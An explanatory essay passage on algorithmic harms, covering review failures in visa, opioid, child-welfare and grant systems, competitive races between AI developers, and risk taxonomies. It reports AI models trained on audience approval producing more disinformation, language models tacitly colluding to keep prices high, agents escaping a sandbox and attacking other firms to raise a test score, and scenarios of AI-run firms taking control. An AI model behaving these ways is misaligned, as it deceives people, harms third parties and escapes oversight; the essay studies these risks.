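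The $6 million Los Angeles award is less than Facebook's average hourly revenue in 2020, so on its own it gives Meta little reason to redesign anything. But thousands of similar claims were waiting, and repeated awards would make the companies pay for some of the harm. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which California allows only for malice, oppression or fraud, and these can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. That finding puts the companies' conduct nearer to the deliberate end of Hoffmann's spectrum than simple negligence would be.

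## Why reviewers and complaints often fail to correct these systems

Lawsuits usually come years after the harm. Institutions have earlier chances to notice that a system is hurting people: staff may review its output, the person affected may appeal, or an employee may warn managers. All of these can fail even when everyone follows the rules.

### The voice check behind British visa cancellations

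In February 2014 a BBC programme exposed organised cheating on TOEIC, an English test that foreign students could use to qualify for British visas. Some candidates had paid fluent speakers to take the speaking test for them. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, used voice-recognition software to search its recordings for voices that appeared under more than one name. Two staff members had to agree before ETS classed a flagged test as invalid.

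According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97% of the recordings, and the reviewers ruled more than half of those invalid and the rest questionable. Times Higher Education's *UK ‘failed to protect’ innocent students in cheating scandal* instead reports that the software flagged virtually every test and that 97% remained under suspicion after the two reviewers had listened. In both accounts, the reviewers cleared very few. Civil Service World's *Home Office may have deported innocent students after English test scandal* reports that 58,459 tests were taken between 2011 and 2014 and that ETS classed 58% of them as invalid. That is nearly 34,000 tests, which matches the Home Office (2019) figure.

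The software flagged 97% of tests, so unless almost everybody cheated, a flag was very weak evidence against any one candidate. If half the candidates had cheated and the software had caught them all, it would still have had to flag 94% of the honest ones to reach 97% overall. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* concluded that cheating was clearly widespread, so many of the accused were probably guilty, but the flags were little help in identifying them.

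Hoffmann suspects automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and accurate than it is. She also suspects anchoring, where people start from the machine's answer and don't move far from it. Both are plausible, but she infers them from the results, and it is unclear what training the listeners had. The listeners moved about 40% of the suspicious tests into the milder category, so they did not simply copy the software.

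Requiring two people to agree is a weaker safeguard than it seems if both know that the software has flagged the recording. Suppose each listener wrongly confirms one honest recording in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of honest recordings. If the flag misleads them about the same recordings, the figure could be as high as 20%. A listener who hears one recording at a time also can't tell that the software has flagged nearly all of them. That is visible only in the totals, which Hoffmann concludes nobody checked.

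The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, relied on ETS in turn and for two years revoked the visa of anyone with an invalid test, without getting expert assurance that the voice evidence was sound. The PIE News' *Innocent students may have been wrongly removed by UK Home Office* reports that about 11,000 people left the country, including 2,500 whom the government forcibly removed. Migrant Voice, which campaigned with the students, highlights the auditors' warning that some innocent people may have had no "adequate opportunity to clear their names".

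### Doctors who follow a score they may not believe

The NarxCare program gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing or overdosing on opioids. The company that sells it says the score should inform decisions, not automate them. But Hoffmann explains that many states require prescribers to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and that police in some states can use its data without a warrant to prosecute doctors and patients. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore rely heavily on the scores, and some patients with chronic pain struggle to get medicine they need.

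A doctor who wrongly overrides a high score may lose their licence, whereas wrongly following one leaves a patient in pain and probably leads to no investigation. If a doctor cares 100 times as much about keeping the licence as about relieving one patient's pain, refusing the prescription becomes the safer choice once prescribing carries more than a 1% chance of losing the licence, so a doctor who is almost certain that the score is wrong may still follow it.

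Automation bias leads reviewers to believe a score, while pressure to comply leads them to follow one they privately disagree with. The records are identical in both cases because the decision matches the score. An agency could distinguish the two by asking reviewers in confidence what they think after seeing the score.

The remedies also differ. Training might reduce automation bias, although Hoffmann notes that explaining a system's output sometimes increases the bias, and that people who know more about AI can distrust it too much. Training would not help a doctor who already doubts the score. That doctor needs different rules, such as legal protection for anyone who overrides a score and records a good reason.

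### Caseworkers who kept their own view

Reviewers do not always defer to a tool's score. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool uses 460 pieces of administrative data to score each child's risk of being removed from home within two years, on a scale from 1 to 20. The county gave randomly chosen teams access to the score and asked them to look at it only after they had discussed the report and reached a view.

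In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. They found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and no significant relationship between scores and decisions overall.

Caseworkers welcomed and never questioned scores that matched their own view. They found middling scores useless, and one described a 12 as "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away by arguing that the tool gave too much weight to old records, or that it couldn't take into account that a family was already seeing a social worker. These objections had some basis, since the tool did not use the contents of the new report.

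The study covers one county shortly after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Its statistical estimate is also imprecise. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with a ten-point higher score raising the odds of an investigation by as much as 80%. The transcripts are better evidence than the regression because they show caseworkers explaining why they disagreed.

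Scores did affect decisions in a larger trial in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals there, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Following the score there seems to have protected children, so a reviewer who ignores a good score can also do harm. The two counties' results may have differed partly because the Douglas County teams formed an opinion before they saw the score, but the agencies and tools probably differed in other ways too.

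*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that, at a child abuse hotline, decisions by less experienced workers matched the tool's scores more closely than decisions by senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. If newer staff rely more on the tool, human review could weaken as senior staff leave, even if the rules stay the same.

The caseworkers in Douglas County had information that the tool lacked, and they risked little by disagreeing with it. Doctors who use NarxCare may know their patients just as well, but they risk much more if they disagree with it.

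### Appeals that repeat the original check

People affected by a decision often know things that no reviewer does, but few of their objections may reach anyone who can act on them. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people. Half of them never learn the reason, so they don't know what to dispute. Of the other 5,000, only 2,000 think an appeal is worth the trouble, and only 200 of those can prove their case. The agency then reverses those 200 decisions. If officials measure errors by counting successful appeals, they will miss the other 9,800.

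South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows that an agency can also dismiss complaints even when it receives millions of them. The grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults with very little income. The South African Social Security Agency checks applicants against government databases, has banks report how much money entered their accounts that month, and refuses anyone who received more than R624. This check can misjudge applicants even when the amount is correct, because it ignores what the money was for.

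*Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of poor adults who had gone without the grant in at least one of three months. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members and took payment through the respondent's account. Another had borrowed from a moneylender to buy food for Christmas.

The regulations barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, so an appeal only reran the same automated checks. Of the respondents who had applied for the grant in its current form, 84% had appealed at least once, but only 5.3% had ever won. The researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which took the government to court over the grant, and they deliberately sampled people who had missed out. But the official approval rate was also low. The Graaff-Reinet Advertiser (2024) reported that the authorities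 had approved about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals.

An appeal that repeats the same test on the same data will give the same answer whether or not the first decision was right, so a low success rate is not evidence of accuracy. The department responsible nevertheless treated it as a good sign. In The Citizen's *Sassa turns down 10 million appeals*, the department's director of appeals, John Mokoele, credited better data checks and said, "Most appellants now realise that even appealing may not yield positive results". Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the claimants' argument that a 99% rejection rate, together with a 33% error rate in the databases, was a "massive red flag".

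Giving up on such a process can be sensible. At a 2% success rate, an appeal over one month's grant is worth about R7 on average. Howson and colleagues interviewed some people who could not afford the fare to a government office and others who had heard from neighbours that appealing changed nothing. Those who did not appeal were more likely to have unreliable internet access or to have applied on someone else's phone. The poorest applicants may therefore be among the least likely to contest a mistake.

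#### The case in court

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. According to the judgment, the National Treasury argued that no other method could prove income as reliably as the bank check, and that appeals would deal with wrongful exclusions. But the government also conceded that the appeal process it was relying on was too narrow because it did not allow further evidence.

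Judge Leonard Twala held that "income" meant money received regularly from work or investments, not one-off gifts or money held for somebody else. Fasken's *Breaking barriers* (2025) explains that the court also required the government to let people submit new evidence on appeal. The government had warned that a narrower definition of income could raise the grant's cost by up to R60 billion a year. Twala found that it had adopted its broad definition to save money by giving the grant to fewer deserving people. If that is right, the exclusions were closer to deliberate than the Starbucks schedules were, although the government was still not aiming to make anyone hungry.

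The finding may be overturned on appeal. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. Three months later it had still not ruled, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people were receiving the grant, while the government had estimated that 18.3 million adults of eligible age had incomes below the threshold.

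According to the judgment, lower approvals also led the Treasury to cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion. Once officials base next year's budget on this year's payments, people the checks wrongly exclude look like people who don't need help. The Institute for Economic Justice says the Treasury has meanwhile pressed the agency to extend the same checks to other grants.

Allowing new evidence would help, but somebody also has to examine the system. In Arkansas, an algorithm sharply cut the hours of home care for some people with disabilities. Hoffmann reports that it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and produced wrong calculations for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Recipients complained repeatedly, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

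### Warnings that change nothing

Employees may notice a problem before anyone outside can prove it. Engineers repeatedly warned that launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather raised the risk of failure, but NASA went ahead in January 1986 and the shuttle exploded. The sociologist Diane Vaughan partly attributed the decision to what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a fault as normal because it has not yet had visible consequences.

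A run of good results can be misleading. If a practice has a 4% chance of causing a disaster each time, it still has a 44% chance of causing none in 20 attempts. After such a run, a person who keeps warning about the practice may sound unreasonable.

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers have failed to learn from disasters such as the Challenger explosion. Harms from fraud scoring or content ranking may be even harder to learn from. Everyone could see that Challenger had exploded, but managers may never hear about a family that was wrongly refused a grant. They can get used to a high error rate without any disaster forcing them to reconsider.

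Incentives make this worse. Kroll and colleagues point out that when a company rewards growth and quick releases, safety work looks like a cost and a delay. They also describe a stress test in which Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model, which left the bank's exposure in place. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

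Organisations can also practise symbolic compliance, adopting the outward forms of safety without changing what they do. They might write documents that nobody uses or commission audits that cannot stop a release. South Africa's grant appeals had a similar weakness. The tribunal consisted of independent professionals from outside the department, but the rules prevented applicants from giving them new information. Nothing suggests that officials set up the tribunal for show, but it gave applicants less protection than they might expect from an independent body.

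Appointing an official critic may not solve the problem. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or others saw it as a formality. They think it matters more whether an organisation has agreed in advance to let certain concerns settle a decision. Large technology companies do this for reliability. Managers set an "error budget", the amount of downtime they will tolerate, and delay new features if a service exceeds it. Leaders can overrule the delay, but they then have to account for doing so.

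Downtime hurts the company itself, so its leaders have a reason to accept such a rule. Facebook did roughly the reverse when it made its engagement measure a condition for changing the ranking. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

Accounts of disasters can make ignored warnings seem more obviously right than they were. Investigators look for the memo that predicted the failure, and are less likely to count memos predicting failures that never happened. An organisation would get little done if it stopped work for every warning, but it could test many of them with little effort. ETS, for example, could have run its software on recordings from candidates whose identity it had confirmed, and counted how many the software flagged.

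### Who gets the blame

In the visa case, engineers built the software, listeners confirmed its flags, ETS passed on the results and civil servants cancelled the visas. Each controlled only part of the process. Scholars call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

Blame may then fall on whoever was closest, whom the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a human operator can absorb the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. Kroll and colleagues apply the term to the operator of the Uber car in Tempe, the only person prosecutors charged. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, whose pilots took most of the blame for its crash. She argues that the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification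 process recognised, so only the pilots could appear to have failed.

The Uber operator still bears some blame because her inattention mattered, but punishing her does not change the arrangement that made inattention likely.

In the South African case, the government told the court that some payments failed because recipients had not updated their bank details or phone numbers. That is probably true in some cases, but it makes people who may not own a phone responsible for keeping the system accurate.

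These cases weaken the claim that nobody is responsible. Nobody caused all the harm alone, but some people had the power to prevent much of it. The Dutch and Australian inquiries identified ministers and senior officials who had made or defended the important decisions. The NTSB faulted Uber itself, and British auditors found that the Home Office had failed to get expert advice before it revoked visas. In South Africa, a minister issued the regulations, and the law required the finance minister to agree to them.

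Outsiders often need an inquiry or a court case to find out who chose a threshold or barred new evidence. The British auditors reported in 2019, five years after the visa cancellations began. Kroll and colleagues recommend traceability, which means keeping records that connect a system's behaviour to the decisions and requirements behind it, but they warn that a company can hide the important decisions among irrelevant documents. Good records would make it easier to identify the person who made a decision and ask them to change it.

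That approach works best when the person can change the rule without giving a competitor an advantage. The South African government can rewrite its own regulations without losing applicants to a rival agency, whereas a company that gives up a profitable but harmful practice may lose customers to one that keeps it.

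## Competition between organisations and the route to catastrophic harm

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell similar AI systems, and each must decide whether to finish its safety testing before a release. If both finish, or both cut testing short, they earn $10 billion each. If only one cuts testing short, it releases first and earns $16 billion, leaving $4 billion for the other. But each company that cuts testing short also makes a serious failure more likely, and a failure would scare customers away from both. On average, each decision to cut testing short costs A and B $4 billion apiece.

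| Profit in $ billion | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| A cuts testing | A 12, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B tests fully, A earns 12 by cutting tests and 10 by testing fully. If B cuts tests, A earns 2 by cutting them too and nothing by testing fully. A does better by cutting whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both cut and earn 2 each instead of 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company wants a failure, but if only one tests fully, it loses most of its customers to the other. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, which would make the result worse without changing what either company does.

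A fine of $3 billion for cutting would solve the problem. A company that cut alone would then earn $9 billion instead of $12 billion, so both companies would test and neither would pay the fine. Companies that compete year after year might test even without a fine, because cutting gains $2 billion once but costs $8 billion in every later year if the rival retaliates. That works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and rivals can't see most safety testing.

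### Models trained to win an audience

Competition also gives companies a reason to train models to do whatever wins customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects honesty. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two versions of each message and picked one.

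El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and articles for false claims and other problems. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

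| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

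Across both methods, the rates rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The trained models also became more persuasive. The trained Llama's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version about 56% of the time, and human participants shown such pairs chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, also about 56%.

The absolute changes are mostly small. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 189% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The link between winning and lying is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's largest relative increase in misrepresentation, 57% with the simpler training method, came with almost no gain in sales. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. The training therefore seems to produce some dishonesty that does not help the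 seller.

No companies competed in this experiment, so it resembles Facebook's choice of ranking target more than the payoff table. The table shows why a company might do such training anyway. A seller who refused to do it would win only about 44% of contests against a rival whose model had Llama's training.

### Models that keep prices high

Sometimes the harm comes from too little competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two language models set prices for two rival firms over 300 rounds. Each model received its firm's production cost, both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of colluding or punishing a rival. The models could communicate only through their prices.

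Production costs 1, and the competitive price is 1.47. When both firms charge that price, neither can gain in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. In the original experiments, GPT-4 set prices averaging about 1.69 even when the prompt said that a lower price usually sells more. A prompt that only repeated the aim of making a profit led to higher prices, and to profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the second prompt and GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79.

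To find out why, the researchers went back to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced a model's notes. A note about avoiding a price war led the model to raise its price by about 5% of the monopolist's markup, and a note about undercutting the rival led it to lower its price by about as much. Avoiding price wars therefore explains part of the result, though probably not all of it.

Fish and colleagues point out that a merchant could ask a chatbot whether it would collude, receive a firm no, and still end up overcharging customers. If several merchants do this in good faith, their customers pay more even though nobody intended it and each model roughly followed its instructions.

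High prices may be harder to sustain in real markets, since many have more than two sellers and changing costs. When Fish and colleagues matched one prompt against the other, the model given the reminder about lower prices earned more than its rival. That gives a firm some reason to choose a more aggressive model, which would push prices down.

In both the pricing experiment and the payoff table, the firms do better by holding back. Their restraint helps outsiders when it prevents unsafe releases but hurts them when it prevents price cuts. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict output, so it could also make AI companies wary of agreeing to slow down.

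### Companies that no longer need people

None of these harms is catastrophic, but several researchers argue that similar pressures could do far more damage once AI does most of the work. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies risks to whole societies by whose actions cause the harm, whether those people act together and whether they do it deliberately. In the first of its six types, nobody in particular is responsible. In the second, a technology's effects are bigger than its makers expected, and in the third they are worse. In the fourth, the makers don't care about the harm. In the fifth and sixth, criminals and states use AI as a weapon. The harm from Facebook's ranking after 2018 arguably moved from the third type towards the fourth as the warnings accumulated.

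Critch and Russell's real-world example of the first type is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. Critch and Russell's story "The Production Web" describes a case in which people can't reverse it.

The scenario begins with competing software companies selling assistants that help managers make profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do almost all of their work, and another version learns to do engineering, including improving the assistants. Within a few years, software and robots can do nearly any job faster and more cheaply than people. Products get cheaper, most workers leave with generous severance pay, and life improves in almost every country. Some companies insist on keeping human workers, but they can't match their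 competitors' prices. Eventually almost every company automates fully or closes.

Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then trade more and more with one another, because they make deals fastest. Together they can soon supply everything they need. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even their own boards can't tell whether they still serve people. By the time everybody agrees that the companies don't, people depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. At worst humanity dies out, and at best it shuts the companies down but faces decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine.

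The early part of the story follows the logic of the payoff table, since a company that keeps its workers loses business to one that doesn't. The later part also assumes that governments fail to act while they still can. Critch and Russell defend this assumption by pointing to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now struggle to regulate. The story further assumes that the companies' software has goals, picked up by imitating business leaders, that don't match human well-being. This mismatch is partly an accident, so competition is not the only cause of the catastrophe.

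### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out a related argument in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments currently serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
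4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a rich industry uses its money to weaken regulation.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may be unable to keep themselves alive.

The third step is the most important and the most open to dispute. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Companies produce what ordinary people want largely because ordinary people earn money by working. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. Harmful ideologies have also been limited, because a movement that destroys its followers tends to die out.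 AI could remove all these constraints by doing the work, enforcing the orders and spreading the ideas itself.

Competition pushes companies and countries to rely less on people. A company that insists on close human oversight may decide more slowly than its rivals, and a country that relies on human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues note that this drift can happen even while every AI system follows its specification. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose influence. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

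Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would only move the problem from the economy to people's relationship with the state. Living on state payments reduces people's leverage over the state and increases its leverage over them.

The main real-world evidence offered for this argument is that governments living on oil money tend to depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. The comparison is useful, but it does not show that the outcome is inevitable, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. It therefore supports building strong institutions before the money arrives at least as much as it supports fatalism. However, Norway's government still needs human workers and officials, so its example tests only part of the argument.

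### Slow erosion and sudden catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause one. On the decisive hypothesis, it happens abruptly, for example when a superintelligent system takes control. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

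Harms that a society could survive individually could still leave it less able to survive later shocks. Suppose a healthy society has a 0.1% chance each year of meeting a shock it can't survive, or about 10% over a century. If damage to its economy, politics and public trust raises the yearly chance to 0.5%, the risk over a century rises to about 39%.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Hackers exploit household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. The last two are plainly misuse, so the hypothesis covers more than structural risk. The hypothesis also differs from Kulveit's argument, in which people could lose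 control of a growing economy without any final collapse.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups both ideas under "gradual loss of control", which it classes as unintentional and involving many agents. On that analysis, much of the protection has to come after a system's release, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs, because better training of any one model would not be enough.

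### Reasons for doubt

Institutions may adapt long before anything like this happens. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or rights can organise and resist, which can slow or reverse a trend. But he also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could set off serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

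The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they mostly explain why that might fail. The record on smaller harms is mixed. The Dutch government compensated parents and New York gave workers a right to predictable schedules, but both acted years after the harm began. They could still act then because the victims had votes, and courts and journalists to help them. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people will use such powers before they lose them.

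Unfair welfare checks are also very different from extinction. The Dutch benefits office had no competitor, and the officials who ran it did not bear the harm. Extinction would kill a company's owners too, which ought to make them careful. In the payoff table, a company gains $6 billion in sales by cutting its testing, whatever its rival does. If the expected cost of the cut to that company were more than $6 billion, it would test fully even without a fine.

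A race towards extinction requires companies to underestimate the danger, or to think that holding back would barely reduce it because others will press on. Either is possible; the Dutch benefits office badly misjudged how many of its suspects were guilty. But the welfare cases show only that organisations can tolerate a known harm for a long time, not how large such harms can become. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications.

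A third objection is that a single misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, may be the nearer danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company's AI agents broke out of a sealed environment, got online and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, Modal Labs and perhaps other firms while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The incident involved one developer's agents and did not depend on a slow transformation of the economy.

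This is a good reason not to neglect accidents in favour of slower threats, but a weaker reason to ignore competition, because a company in a race has less time to find out how its agents behave. In a September 2026 letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws warned of a catastrophe resulting from the laboratories' "rush to build highly capable AI systems" before solving the problems of alignment and safety.

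### AI developers under pressure

People inside the leading AI companies describe a situation much like the one in the payoff table. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories say that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

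According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing down, but they did not ask for a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

Employees are well placed to know how much pressure they face, although "our rivals would overtake us" is also a convenient excuse. One would expect two companies in a prisoner's dilemma to support common rules, because both would gain from a binding agreement. But a company that expects no such rules can support them without giving anything up, so what companies do unilaterally is better evidence.

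AI companies have sometimes slowed down on their own. Altman said that the July incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, according to Axios. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had also delayed training. So companies can resist competitive pressure. But OpenAI's pause followed a serious and embarrassing breach, which would have given it more reason to stop. The pause is therefore weaker evidence that a company would stop for a danger that had not yet materialised.

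Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a set of laws in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of AI's builders and the societies that govern it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the main proposals: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and broader measures to pace development.

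*AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. So a company can accept some restraint before the law requires it, though 14 days may be a small sacrifice.

Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A rule that slows everyone can protect the leading company, which is a good reason for somebody else to write it, but the rule may still be necessary. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals were not well received outside Anthropic.

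Financial and geopolitical pressures also make it harder to slow AI development. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that American companies and policymakers fear losing their lead to China if they slow down alone. A US law could work like the fine in the payoff table for every company it covers, but it would not cover Chinese developers unless the two governments reached an agreement that each could verify.

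## Whether the two categories hide structural risk

Governments are unlikely to restrain competition between AI developers if they think AI hurts people only when criminals use it or it malfunctions. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that people should stop sorting existential risks ("x-risks") this way. He thinks most AI x-risk is structural, like climate change, because he expects companies to deploy AI recklessly when much of the harm would fall on other people. He objects that "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable and that "misuse" suggests a villain. He argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal gain.

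Most current schemes for classifying AI risks have more than two categories, so the complaint that "misuse" and "accident" hide structural risk may be out of date. One way to find out is to examine the cases of fraud scoring, policing, content ranking and the Uber crash.

### Schemes with more than two categories

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. It covers two systemic risks, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The report deals only with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, so a fraud score or a patrol forecast is out of scope. The 2025 edition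 also discussed bias and privacy, but the new one concentrates on risks from the most capable models and leaves broader concerns to other bodies, such as a United Nations panel. It mentions pressure to put speed before safety only as one of the obstacles to managing risk.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI developer Google DeepMind, uses four categories. In misuse, a user tells the AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. A mistake is harm the AI did not know it would cause. Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. This last definition is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of replacing one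 actor, and Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper.

Shah and colleagues set aside both mistakes and structural risks. They focus on harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, and they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system and introducing it in stages, will usually stop mistakes from becoming that serious. They exclude structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer would struggle to create. They expect better alignment techniques to help with these risks indirectly, by letting regulators hold models to requirements that are hard to define precisely.

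That is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, and Shah and colleagues say that technical work is only half of what is needed. But their examples of structural risk range from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to shifts in the military balance between states. A developer has far more control over some of these than others. For example, Google decides how YouTube ranks videos but cannot determine the military balance between states.

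The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the risk of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and its safety chapter applies only to providers of such models, "not AI systems". According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Hoffmann works, these companies must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could include competitive pressure in that search, but none of the four compulsory topics is about incentives as such.

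### Coding risks by agent, intent and timing

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing documents and codes each by who or what causes it, whether it is intentional and whether it arises before or after deployment. It attributes 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. The rest come from people and AI together or have no clear cause. Intentional and unintentional risks make up 35% each, and 62% of all the risks arise after deployment.

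This coding does not record why people acted or who gained, but Slattery and colleagues also sort risks by subject. One of their 24 subjects, competitive dynamics, belongs to a wider group called socioeconomic and environmental harm. More than 75% of the documents discussed that group, so researchers have not overlooked everything outside misuse and accident. But the group also includes pollution and inequality, so the figure doesn't show how many documents discuss incentives.

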